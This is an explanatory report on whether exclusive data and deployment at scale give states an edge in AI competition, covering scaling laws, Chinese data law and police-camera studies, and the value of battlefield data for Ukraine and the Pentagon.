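# Data Asymmetry and Scale as Sources of Advantage in AI Competition Between States

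## What are data asymmetry and scale, and why might they favour one state over another?

Data asymmetry exists when one state can train or test artificial intelligence (AI) on useful data that its rival cannot obtain. Deployment at scale means putting the same software improvement into use across many machines, units or users. Governments treat both as sources of national power, as well as better-known ones such as advanced chips and research talent. China designated data a "factor of production" in 2020, alongside land, labour, capital and technology, according to *The People's Republic of Data* (2026) by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress.

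An army with thousands of hours of combat drone video can learn from data its rival lacks. Another army may hold no secret data but still have an advantage because it can send a better navigation program to ten thousand drones overnight. That advantage comes from having the drones, the network that reaches them and people who know how to use them.

### How an AI system is built, run and updated

Modern AI finds patterns in examples, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. An AI model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights (more than a trillion in some of the largest models). During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, across billions of examples.

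*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect raw data and clean it by deleting duplicates, filtering out harmful material and putting everything into a consistent format. They then pre-train the model on a huge and varied body of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad abilities but isn't specialised for any particular task.

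In fine-tuning, developers adapt the base model to a particular task by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. This stage needs far less computing power than pre-training but often a lot of human labour, because people have to label examples or grade answers. A small amount of rare data can make the most difference at this stage. For example, a state with labelled pictures of its enemy's vehicles would use them here. Developers then connect the model to an interface, safety filters and other software, and release the result.

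Running the trained model to get answers or actions is called inference, and it takes computing power every time. "Reasoning" systems, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, take considerably more. After release, developers gather feedback and fine-tune the model again, or link it to a database of recent facts, to avoid repeating the expensive pre-training. Deployed machines receive the update, and their sensors and logs may supply the data for the next one.

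### What keeps a rival out

Much training data gives no state an edge, because anyone can collect it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argues that leading developers have largely exhausted the open web and that public text now gives little advantage. The scarce data is in company records, paywalled databases and the output of machines. Data is exclusive when secrecy, law, contract or the cost of collection stops a rival from getting it.

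Secrecy is the most obvious of these barriers. The Pentagon holds surveillance reports and battlefield assessments that no foreign developer can see. Its AI models could read this material but not learn from it, but The Decoder reported in 2026 that officials were discussing secure environments where companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. Secrecy can also hinder the state that holds the data. ExecutiveGov, in *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, quotes the Pentagon's second-ranking official complaining that outdated classification procedures were "trapping vital data in stovepipes".

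China makes the heaviest use of law to keep data in the country. According to Cory's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2026), a firm must pass a government security assessment before sending "important data" abroad, and the term is defined loosely enough to give regulators wide discretion over what to block. In September 2025 the authorities penalised Dior for transferring personal information to its French parent company without approval. *China's AI/ML Data Environment* (2025), from NSDPI, a University of Virginia institute, describes the purpose as ensuring that foreigners can neither access nor control Chinese data. These laws also constrain Chinese developers. They limit what the super-apps WeChat and Alipay may share with other firms, as Luong notes in *Two Loops* (2026), so data that the United States cannot obtain may also be unavailable to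 most of China's AI industry.

Contracts can restrict who has access to commercial data. Map companies license their data to other firms, and firms without a licence cannot use it. Contracts are probably the weakest barrier to data passing between states, since a supplier can usually find a second customer, at home or abroad, unless the contract or the law forbids it.

Data can also give a state an advantage because it is expensive to produce. The web holds trillions of words but no comparable archive of how a robot's hand should grip a shirt, so that data has to be created. At a government centre in Hubei province, close to 100 humanoid robots under human control fold clothes, iron and wipe tables hundreds of times a day. Cory counts more than 40 such state-funded centres that China had announced by December 2025, about two dozen of them running. Another rich country could build its own,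 given money and time. Two of the leading Chinese robotics firms, AgiBot and Fourier, have also published training datasets for anyone to use, so some of this expensive data is no longer exclusive.

### Why data is not oil

Unlike a barrel of oil, data is non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use it at once without using it up. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) gives the example of software that helps doctors diagnose skin cancer. A program trained only on one hospital's patients learns from a small sample. If all the hospitals pool their images, each hospital's program can learn from all of them, and no hospital loses any images.

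Although data is non-rival, its owner can still keep it from others by encrypting it, monitoring who copies it and refusing to sell. Jones and Tonetti suggest that large datasets may be easier to withhold than ideas, which spread as engineers change jobs. Companies developing driverless cars, for example, use publicly known machine learning methods but keep their driving records private. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm may also hoard data for fear that a competitor will use it to displace the firm, even where wide sharing would leave society better off. A state that regards its rival as a military threat has at least as strong a motive to withhold data.

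Theft also affects data differently from oil, because a country whose dataset is copied still has all of its data. It loses only the asymmetry, and it may not notice that loss.

### Copying software is cheap, using it is not

Software is also non-rival. In Jones and Tonetti's example, the same trained algorithm can drive one car, a thousand or a million. An organisation with more users therefore gains more from the same software. An update that saves each user an hour a week saves a thousand hours a week for an organisation with a thousand users and a million hours for one with a million, but it costs the same to write.

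An extra copy of an AI system may cost almost nothing, but running it takes computing power for every user. A better flight program is useless to a state with no aircraft to put it in, and an update cannot reach a vehicle that has lost its connection. Security rules, staff training and habit also limit how organisations use these systems.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified AI work, suggests how widely a military could deploy AI and what can slow it down. Military Times, in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026), reported more than 1.7 million unique users nine months after launch, out of over 3 million personnel the platform is meant to serve. Each new model must undergo security testing involving two defence agencies before it is added. The user count includes anyone who has tried the system and does not measure how much better they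 now do their jobs.

A large population also doesn't guarantee wide use of AI. In 2023, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding told a Senate committee that China lagged far behind America in adopting cloud computing and industrial software, according to the South China Morning Post article *China's adoption of AI isn't as great as Washington fears*. Luong, writing three years later, instead stresses China's unmatched manufacturing base, connected factories and subsidies for AI adoption. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a country can have more factories than any other and still be slow to put new software into the average one.

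### The feedback loop

Data and scale may also reinforce each other. Good software attracts users, their use produces data, and the data improves the software, which attracts more users. If that is right, a small early lead could grow by itself.

Jones and Tonetti put the idea into a few lines of algebra, with self-driving cars as the example. A firm's output Y depends on its labour L and its data D:

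Y = D^η × L

The exponent η (eta) stands for how much data matters. Each trip generates data, so data grows in proportion to output: D = k × Y, where k reflects how much of its own and other firms' data the firm can use. Putting the second equation into the first gives

Y = (k^η × L)^(1/(1−η))

The outer exponent, 1/(1−η), represents the feedback loop. If data does not matter, η is 0 and doubling the labour doubles the output. With η at 0.1, doubling the labour multiplies output by about 2.16, and with η at 0.5 it multiplies output by four. The return to scale therefore depends on the size of η, which this simple model takes as given. The k term also implies that a country whose firms pool their data gets more out of the same activity than one whose firms keep it apart. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge a rival approach in which data only reduces forecasting errors. Errors cannot fall below zero,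 so on that view the returns to data have a ceiling and the feedback loop eventually stops.

In 2021 Rear Admiral Michael Studeman, then head of intelligence for the US military command covering the Indo-Pacific, argued that the worldwide spread of Chinese technology products was giving Beijing more data for machine learning. Whoever "has the most data and begins first can learn the quickest", he said in Defense One's *China's Aggressive Data Push Worries Military Intel Officials*. The article gave the example of self-driving cars. The more cars a company sells, the more road conditions they record, and one software update passes the benefit to all of them. The article extended this reasoning from technology companies to nations, but gave no evidence that a state can collect and use data as a single carmaker does. Defense One did not expect footage from China's street cameras to bring an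 advantage on the battlefield, though it is useful for facial recognition.

Luong has a more developed version with two loops. In the digital loop, Chinese laboratories publish their models, outside developers adapt them, and the laboratories build on each other's improvements. In the physical loop, cheap models used in factories and robots produce operating data that improves the models. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong where camera data helped AI to improve quality inspection, cutting equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saving more than 1 million renminbi (about $140,000) a year. This is decent evidence that the factory benefited from its own data, but it does not establish that the gain grew from one round to the next or spread to other factories.

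So the loop is best treated as a hypothesis, and it can fail at any link. Use may produce no training data. OpenAI, for example, has stated that information Pentagon staff enter on GenAI.mil stays inside the government's environment and does not train its public or commercial models. The data may also exist but never be combined. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, described China's high-quality data in 2025 as "fragmented and scattered". Even when combined, extra data may add little to what a model has already learned. A convincing case for the loop would need evidence that several successive improvements came from deployment data, and that a rival could not have achieved them another way.

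### The "Saudi Arabia of data"

Much of the public argument goes back to Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had earlier run Google's business in China. Lee told a forum in September 2018 that if data were the oil of the AI era, China would be its Saudi Arabia. His reasoning, as reported in *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil* (Gao and Wu, 2018), was that China produced dozens of times as much data as the United States from mobile payments, meal deliveries and shared bicycles. He expected China to catch up in AI technology within five years. Two months later he added the argument from scale, saying that the global race was no longer about who could invent AI but about who could implement it faster and better (Fortune, *Ex-Google Exec Kai-Fu Lee Says China Is Winning the Race to Implement*, 2018).

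The comparison also appeared in Lee's book *AI Superpowers*, and policymakers in Washington quickly took it up. US senators "devoured advance galleys" of the book, according to The Wire China. Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, later wrote with a co-author in the *New York Times* that data was the oil of the 21st century and that China was winning the contest for it.

Specialists objected almost at once. MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019) compared data on five dimensions (quantity, depth, quality, diversity and access) and found American strengths in several. The evidence was mixed even on quantity, since Facebook then had 2.3 billion users worldwide and WeChat had 1.1 billion, most of them in China. In *The United States Can Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies*, Ryseff (2020) argued that careful selection and labelling usually matter more than the amount of data.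 *Messier than Oil*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, extended the doubts to military AI.

Lee's five-year forecast period ended in 2023 with American companies ahead, and they were still ahead when The Wire China revisited the forecast in early 2025. Chinese laboratories then closed much of the gap during that year. Luong attributes their progress largely to open collaboration and more efficient model designs, and hardly at all to the payment and delivery records that Lee had emphasised. Neither the missed forecast nor the partial recovery is a clean test of the claim, because the breakthrough came in language models, which learned mostly from public text, and China did not have an unusually large supply of that kind of data.

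Washington's emphasis has since shifted from data to computing power. In June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) listed data as one factor alongside talent, capital, energy and computing power, and singled out computing power as America's advantage. The worry about data has narrowed to factory, company and robot data that nobody can scrape from the web.

A state's belief that it holds such an advantage, or its fear that the other state does, may affect what limits on AI it will accept. Restraint here means holding back from developing or using a capability, alone or by agreement. Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Breakout is a rapid move from complying with a limit to violating it in a militarily useful way.

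## Does having more data make a country's AI better?

More data usually improves an AI model, but each addition helps less than the one before. A country with plenty of data on a task gains little from having twice as much as its rival. It gains far more from data on a task for which the rival has almost none. Kai-Fu Lee could therefore have been right about the volume of China's payment and delivery records but wrong about how much they would help its AI.

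### Diminishing returns

Developers test a language model on text that it did not see in training. They check how much probability it gave to each word that actually came next, and turn the result into a single number, the loss. A lower loss means better predictions. For a model of a given size, loss falls along a smooth curve as the training data grows. Researchers call the formula for such a curve a scaling law:

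L(D) = E + B / D^b

Here L is the loss and D is the amount of training data. E is the irreducible error, which no amount of data removes, because nobody can predict every word a person will write. The rest, B / D^b, is the reducible error, and b determines how fast it falls as D grows. Researchers find B and b by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs.

This is a simplified form of the law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), better known as the Chinchilla paper. The original law has another term for the error from the model's limited size. If the size is fixed, that term is constant and can be included in E.

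Suppose b is 0.3. Four times the data divides the reducible error by 4^0.3, or about 1.5, which removes about a third of it. Ten times the data halves the error, and halving it again takes another tenfold increase, to a hundred times the original amount. The table also includes a b of 0.353 from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which fitted the law to a collection of public web text.

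| Data multiplied by | Reducible error removed if b = 0.3 | Reducible error removed if b = 0.353 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 22% |
| 4 | 34% | 39% |
| 10 | 50% | 56% |
| 100 | 75% | 80% |

Total loss falls by an even smaller proportion. In the 2023 fit, E is about 1.87. For a model so large that its size no longer limits it, the reducible error is about 0.20 after training on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and 0.09 after a trillion. Ten times the data therefore lowers total loss by only about 5 percent.

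Even a small drop in loss can matter a great deal, however. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives the loss of the company's models on a sample of its own computer code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76, only a sixth lower than GPT-4, though later training that this measure does not capture also contributed to such models' abilities. OpenAI does not know where the floor E lies, but expects smaller drops in loss to bring larger jumps in ability as models approach it. If that is right, usefulness need not show diminishing returns even when loss does, which is probably the best reason not to dismiss a rival's larger dataset.

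The scaling law is more reliable when the models being predicted are close in scale to the models used to fit it. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, fitted it to models trained on up to 100 billion tokens and predicted the loss at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41 percent. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's predictions got much worse as the gap in computing power grew between the models used for the fit and the models being predicted. Such a curve is therefore unsuitable for forecasting which country will lead in five years.

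Data is also useless without the computing power to train on it. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The Chinchilla team concluded that developers should increase N and D in about equal proportion as computing power grows. With a hundred times the computing power, a developer should therefore use about ten times as many weights and ten times as much data. The team tested this by training Chinchilla with the same computing budget as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on a broad set of exam-style questions, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher.

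The result shows how much data can matter, but it also implies a limit on the value of a large national stock of text, because a developer's computing budget determines how much text it can use well. A state with ten times its rival's text and the same number of chips would have to leave most of that text out or train a model too small to learn much from it. It could still gain some benefit by selecting the best tenth.

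### Having the only data on a task

The formula assumes that new data resembles the old. A model may learn more from a few thousand photographs of something new to it than from another million photographs of the same streets, which mostly repeat what it has already learned.

If one state trains a model to detect a rare disease on a million scans and another state has only a thousand, the second state's reducible error is about eight times as large when b is 0.3. If the first state doubles its scans to two million, the ratio rises only to about ten. If the second state finds 9,000 more scans, the ratio drops to about four. A small acquisition by the state that is behind changes the gap far more than a large one by the leader, so an advantage in exclusive data depends heavily on keeping the rival's data close to zero.

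At zero the formula gives an infinite error, which makes no sense. In practice a developer with no scans of the disease would start from a model trained on other scans, which would do better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), which studies how to mix one scarce kind of data with plentiful general text, cites evidence that good text in one language can partly substitute for missing text in another. The value of exclusive data therefore depends on how well the best public alternative can replace it.

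Data in some fields has few good substitutes. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists languages other than English, high-quality code, mathematics and medicine as areas of acute scarcity. It also notes that the supply of web text grows roughly linearly while computing power for AI grows exponentially. As that continues, general text becomes the limiting factor for everyone, and a state with a good private collection in a scarce field has data that a rival can't replace just by buying more chips.

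### Getting more out of less data

A developer short of data can train a model on the same text several times. The model learns less from each repeat, and eventually it begins to overfit, memorising its examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) measured overfitting in hundreds of models with up to a billion weights and up to 16 passes through the data. Larger models overfit sooner. Past a threshold that depends on the amount of data, another pass makes the model worse, and the developer does better to use the computing power for a larger model.

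Better training methods can get more out of a small dataset. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to train a model on a fixed amount of text with no limit on computing power. They combined repeated passes over the text with stronger regularisation (techniques that discourage memorising), larger models, and ensembles, which pool the predictions of several models. The combination matched the standard method with 5.17 times less data. In a separate test on mathematical text, the reduction was 17.5-fold. The main experiment used only 200 million tokens, whereas leading models are trained on trillions, but the team's scaling laws predict that the reduction persists with more data. These methods suit exclusive datasets, which are often small, but they also help a rival that has obtained a small sample of such data.

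Developers can also improve the data itself. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of published model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy tests. With better data, a developer could reach the same performance using a twelfth of the computing power, whereas better model design cut the computing power needed to a little over a quarter. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025 the collections drew on scrapes of the whole web, and a trained filter picked out the pages most likely to improve a model.

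All of these collections were public, so American and Chinese developers could download the same files. Better data accounted for much of the progress, but neither country had exclusive access to it. Patel and Han warn that their result may not hold for the largest models, which have room to absorb mediocre text and may depend less on careful selection. They also think better model design mattered mainly because it made it possible to use far more computing power, a benefit their measure does not count.

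Synthetic data, meaning text or images generated by a model, is another substitute. Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models, with up to 3 billion weights, on web text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. With large training budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training on rephrased pages alone gave no speed-up. Models trained only on synthetic textbooks did noticeably worse than those trained on web text, which fits the theory that models lose quality when trained on other models' output, known as "model collapse".

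In this experiment, a generator with about 8 billion weights produced training text as good as that of larger ones, so a state that is behind in AI doesn't need a frontier model to make useful synthetic data. (Distillation, or training on the outputs of a rival's stronger model, is a different shortcut.) But the generator was rewriting real pages, and the rewritten text worked best when combined with other real pages. Rewording a million medical articles won't show how an unstudied disease looks on a scan. Synthetic data is therefore a much better substitute for more of the data a state already has than for data that only another state has.

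Training in simulated tasks can reduce the need for stored data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. For coding, the score may come from running the model's code to see whether it works. The model produces its own examples, but this takes computing power and the work of building good tasks and ways to score them. The method is easiest where a computer can check success, as in programming and mathematics, and harder where success depends on how people or physical objects behave.

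*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time when developers expanded reinforcement learning. Developers also started using more computing power for each answer in the same months, so the analysis cannot isolate the effect of the training. Another measure, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, training in simulated tasks, like training on data, helps most with the situations it covers.

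OpenAI's record also suggests that recent gains do not depend mainly on having more data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times faster. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automated research. Data may still have played a part, since pretraining research can include better use of data, but OpenAI did not name an exclusive national dataset as a cause.

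### Police cameras and Chinese facial recognition

The best evidence on whether a government's data helps its country's companies comes from *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), a study of facial recognition in China. Police there film the streets and hire AI firms to analyse the video. A firm may then use the data, or an algorithm it trained on the data, to build products for private customers, such as software that tracks shoppers through a store. One 2018 contract with a police department in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

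The economists identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and matched them against nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found 1,095 firms with at least one contract. Chinese firms must register new software and major upgrades with a ministry, so the economists could count each firm's products over time. A machine-learning program used the products' descriptions to sort them by intended customer. It was right 72 percent of the time when the economists tested it, and its errors add some noise to the results.

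The economists could not observe which footage each firm received, so they used as a proxy the number of high-resolution cameras per person that the local government had bought by the contract date. They classed a contract with a public security agency as data-rich if the prefecture (an administrative area below a province) had above-median camera capacity, and as data-scarce if capacity was below the median. In their summary of the firms, 387 had a data-rich first contract and 532 had a data-scarce one.

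Better firms may win more police contracts, so simply comparing firms with and without contracts would mislead. The study therefore used a triple-difference design, which compares each firm before and after its first contract, firms that have won a contract with firms that have not yet done so, and data-rich contracts with data-scarce ones. Statistical controls account for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affect the whole industry at once.

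Three years after a data-scarce contract, a firm had released about 5.8 more commercial products than the model would otherwise predict, compared with about 7.7 more after a data-rich contract. The difference of about 1.9 products is the estimated effect of the extra data, and equals 20.2 percent of the firms' output before the contract. The study's standard error implies a plausible range of roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products. At eighteen months, the estimated difference was only about half a product, too small to distinguish from chance.

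Data-rich contracts also led to 2.9 more government products, an increase of 51.9 percent. Police work might have left firms with fewer engineers for commercial products, but commercial releases rose too. Most of that rise occurred whether or not the contract was data-rich, and the extra data explains only the additional 1.9 commercial releases.

Beraja and colleagues spent much of the paper testing other explanations:

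- **Selection.** Firms with data-rich contracts were older and better funded, and had already produced more software. But their output was not growing faster before the contract. The result also held when the economists allowed firms to develop differently according to age, funding and past output.
- **Capital and local wealth.** A data-rich contract might bring more money or access to richer customers. Controlling for the contract's value, its tasks and local income per person did not change the estimate.
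- **Reputation.** Winning such a contract might simply advertise a firm's quality. The effect remained among subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract through another subsidiary, and so had less to prove.
- **Political connections.** The effect remained without contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, and without contracts from a firm's home province, where its connections are likely to be strongest.

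The firms also wrote more software for storing and moving data after a data-rich contract, which suggests that they had learned to handle large datasets. When the economists accounted for how much each firm stood to gain from such learning, the commercial result barely changed. They conclude that the data and the algorithms trained on it probably helped directly.

Bombardini (2021), in *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, questioned an earlier draft's use of cameras per person as a measure. If the city of Harbin has 10.6 million people and 100,000 cameras, and Daqing has 2.9 million people and 50,000 cameras, Daqing has more cameras per person, but Harbin probably records more faces. The published paper argues that a dense network produces better training data because it records the same face many times, and reports that using the total number of cameras gives the same result.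 Bombardini also suggested that prefectures with many cameras might be good at picking firms with growth potential. The published tests make this less likely but cannot rule it out, because officials may notice promise that company records don't show.

This is good evidence that exclusive government data helped some Chinese firms bring out more products. It does not show that China's AI overtook any other country's, because every firm in the comparison was Chinese. The outcome was the number of software products registered, not their accuracy. The data also came from a single industry, where firms need the kind of data police collect, and ended in 2019, before large language models dominated the field. Footage from police cameras would do little to improve a system that writes code. Helping selected firms may also not benefit the country as a whole, since the economists acknowledge that giving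 data to some firms could discourage others from entering the market.

### Does repression produce better data?

Some of the same economists later asked whether autocracy and AI innovation can strengthen each other (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023, *AI-tocracy*). They found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after political unrest. To check that the unrest caused the purchases, they used changes in weather, which affect whether people go out to protest, and got similar results. Places that had already bought more of this technology had less unrest in weather that would normally encourage it.

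The firms benefited as well. Within two years of winning a first public security contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent, and was three times as likely to begin exporting. Its output of both commercial and government software increased. The economists also looked for harm to firms without contracts, such as lost customers or staff, and found none, which partly answers the concern that selected firms gained at the expense of the rest.

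The 48.6 percent includes the effect of everything that came with the contract, such as money and a reliable customer, so it does not estimate the value of data alone. The 20.2 percent in the earlier study, by contrast, came from comparing one kind of police contract with another. Beraja and colleagues also caution that China's AI innovation does not come primarily from repression, nor its political stability primarily from AI. Their study supports the narrower claim that government purchases of AI for control can fund products that then sell elsewhere.

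Repression may also damage the data a government collects. The political scientist Eddie Yang (not the Yang who co-wrote the facial-recognition studies) calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. People who fear punishment change what they say, so the records contain less information about what they think, and a model trained on them learns less. Yang tested the idea with an AI experiment and data on Chinese censorship. The abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports that AI became less accurate at censorship where past censorship and repression had been greater.

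Yang's work also shows that different data can help a model more than additional data of the same kind. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), large additional amounts of censored text barely improved the model, but posts on similar subjects by Chinese-language Twitter users, who could write more freely, improved it significantly. The text a Chinese censor most needed was therefore on an American platform. Carnegie Endowment (2026) makes the same point about X (formerly Twitter) and Facebook, and adds that old examples go out of date because users keep inventing puns and euphemisms to get past the censors.

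The problem probably affects speech more than faces. People can stop posting about politics more easily than they can avoid every street camera, which may be why police data helped facial-recognition firms while censored text was of little use to a censorship model. Yang warns in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that censored and propagandistic text from authoritarian states can also affect the output of AI developed in democracies, whose developers train on it.

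### Who holds which civilian data

China's strength is the data its government holds. In 2019 Li Keqiang, then premier, said that government agencies controlled 80 percent of the country's data, a remark Beraja and colleagues quote. The figure is a politician's round number, but it is consistent with their finding that firms valued access to police data. The government has since set up a National Data Bureau to oversee how agencies and companies manage data and to develop a market for it.

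Owning data has not made it easy for China to use. NSDPI describes data silos and local protectionism as continuing obstacles to China's plans. Beijing can order agencies to share, but someone still has to put the records into the same format, check them and persuade local officials to give up control of something valuable. A market for these records could be China's most important data reform. Its success would be measured by how many developers train on pooled records, not by the number of new offices and policies.

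American companies' data is more international than Chinese companies' data. Ryseff pointed out in 2020 that comparing China's population with America's leaves out the foreign customers of companies such as Google and Facebook, which dominated markets in Europe, Latin America, Africa and most of Asia. Chinese companies had few foreign users, so their datasets were, in Ryseff's words, "largely blind to conditions outside of China", and models trained on them would perform poorly abroad. TikTok, created by the Chinese company ByteDance, is an exception, and the spread of Chinese apps and cars since 2020 has probably weakened the point. But a company with users in a hundred countries automatically collects varied data, and the scaling law does not account for variety.

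This advantage belongs more to American companies than to the American state. Privacy law and the companies' own interests limit what they share with the government, and competing companies, like Chinese agencies, do not pool their records. A firm in California may know more about how people in Brazil talk than any Chinese developer does, while a government laboratory also in California has no access to that data. Whether the data would be useful to a military is a separate question.

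The US government also holds results from scientific experiments that took decades and cost billions of dollars, so a rival could not reproduce them quickly. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that directs the Department of Energy to train scientific AI models on federal research data. The order describes the government's scientific datasets as the largest such collection in the world.

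But many American scientific datasets are open to anyone, including Chinese researchers. Beraja and colleagues cite earlier research on government-backed maps of the human genome and satellite maps of the Earth, which influenced private biotechnology and mining because anyone could use them. Open data speeds up science but creates no asymmetry. The Genesis Mission could create one only with data that the government restricts, or by connecting open datasets to computing power and laboratories that a rival lacks, though in the second case the advantage would not really come from the data.

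China's best prospects may lie in the data from its factories and state-funded robot training centres. So little robot data exists anywhere that each addition helps developers more than it will once data is plentiful. This also makes China's lead fragile, because a rival that starts with almost nothing gains most from its first good dataset, and it could begin with those that Chinese robotics companies have published.

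Factory data may also be less general than its volume suggests. Readings from one company's welding machines may be of little use for another's. Counting factories or training centres cannot show how widely the data applies. A fair test would compare how robots trained on Chinese data and robots trained elsewhere perform in unfamiliar homes and factories.

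## What are battlefield and classified data worth to a military?

Battlefield and classified data are worth most to a military when people have already labelled them and they show the opponent it expects to fight, in conditions like those of the next battle. Much of the data that armed forces collect lacks at least one of these qualities.

In *Messier than Oil* (2020), CSET asked whether China's large supply of civilian data would help it develop AI weapons faster than the United States, and thought this unlikely. It considered total volume a poor measure, because a country can be ahead in one application and behind in another. The advantage goes to the country that first has digitized, cleaned and labelled data ready to train an algorithm for a particular application. CSET also expected records of shoppers and taxi rides to be of little use in combat, since each military application needs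 data from its own environment.

### Why civilian data transfers badly to combat

A model that learned from one set of conditions becomes less accurate in another, which researchers call distribution shift. Take a detector that finds 95 percent of vehicles in clear view but only 60 percent of those under nets or trees (the numbers are invented). Its overall score depends on how often each situation occurs:

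share of vehicles found = p × 95% + (1 − p) × 60%

If 90 percent of the vehicles in the developer's test pictures are in clear view, the detector finds 91.5 percent of all the vehicles. At the front, where crews hide their vehicles, 20 percent might be in clear view, and the same detector would then find only 67 percent.

More pictures of vehicles in clear view would barely help. If they raised accuracy on those vehicles from 95 to 97 percent, overall accuracy at the front would rise only from 67 to 67.4 percent. A much smaller set of pictures of hidden vehicles might raise accuracy on them from 60 to 75 percent, which would bring overall accuracy at the front to 79 percent. A modest combat dataset can therefore be worth more to an army than a huge commercial one.

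The correct label for an object can also change. If soldiers start driving civilian vans, a model that learned to treat vans as harmless will be wrong, and training it further on the old labels will reinforce the mistake. In war, the enemy also causes such changes on purpose. A tank crew has good reason to confuse a drone, whereas other drivers aren't trying to confuse a driverless car.

Kot, Nebe and Taddeo (2025) argue in *Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence* that training on combat data makes military AI more robust, and they use jamming as an example. A drone company working in a war zone routinely logs its flights, and the logs record how enemy jamming disrupted the link between the drone and its operator. Developers can use these logs to build drones that cope better with jamming. A parcel company's flight records would contain few such cases, however many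 flights it had made. The argument is sensible, though they offer no experiment that measures the improvement.

### Where CSET's claims have held up

Language models are the main exception to CSET's view that little transfers from commercial to military use. These models learned mostly from public text, yet the US military uses them widely. In May 2026 the Pentagon told Congress that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used its GenAI.mil platform to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. Military Times reports that the job traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. The difference is large, but the comparison is the department's own and concerns paperwork for an exercise.

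The United States has also reportedly used a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude, in the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro and in its attack on Iran, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. An army can therefore start with a commercial model to summarise reports or draft plans, but it still needs pictures of camouflaged guns to train a model to find them in infrared images.

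CSET's conclusion about China survives this exception, because both countries had the public text.

A rival that judged the Pentagon's archives by size alone would overestimate how much of their data is ready for training AI. ExecutiveGov reports that an Air Force notice in August 2026 described a backlog of about 140 million paper pages, which must be scanned before an algorithm can learn from them. The notice also described frequent overclassification. In October, the Pentagon ordered a pilot of AI tools for classifying and declassifying documents, with a first version due within 180 days.

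### Ukraine opens its archive

Ukraine has gone further than most countries in turning combat records into training data. In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just moved from the digitalisation ministry to become defence minister, announced that allies would be able to train their AI on Ukrainian data. The Independent's *Ukraine offers valuable wartime combat data to allies* describes an archive of systematically logged combat statistics and millions of hours of drone footage.

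The first platform to open that month, the Dataroom, was for Ukrainian firms only. Gosselin-Malo (2026), in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*, explains that the data was too sensitive for foreign companies. Brave1, a government-backed defence technology organisation, built the platform with the American data analysis company Palantir. Firms use it to train and test software for interceptor drones, which find and destroy the Shahed-type attack drones that Russia launches at Ukraine. Ukraine's military commander, Oleksandr Syrskyi, had said Russia was making more than 400 of these drones a day and planned to make 1,000. Ukraine can't easily train enough skilled pilots to meet attacks of that size, so it wants interceptors that can find targets on their own.

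On March 12 Fedorov announced a platform offering allies constantly updated datasets, including what he described as millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights. In April Ukraine agreed to give German partners access to data from its military systems, including DELTA, which its forces use to follow the battle.

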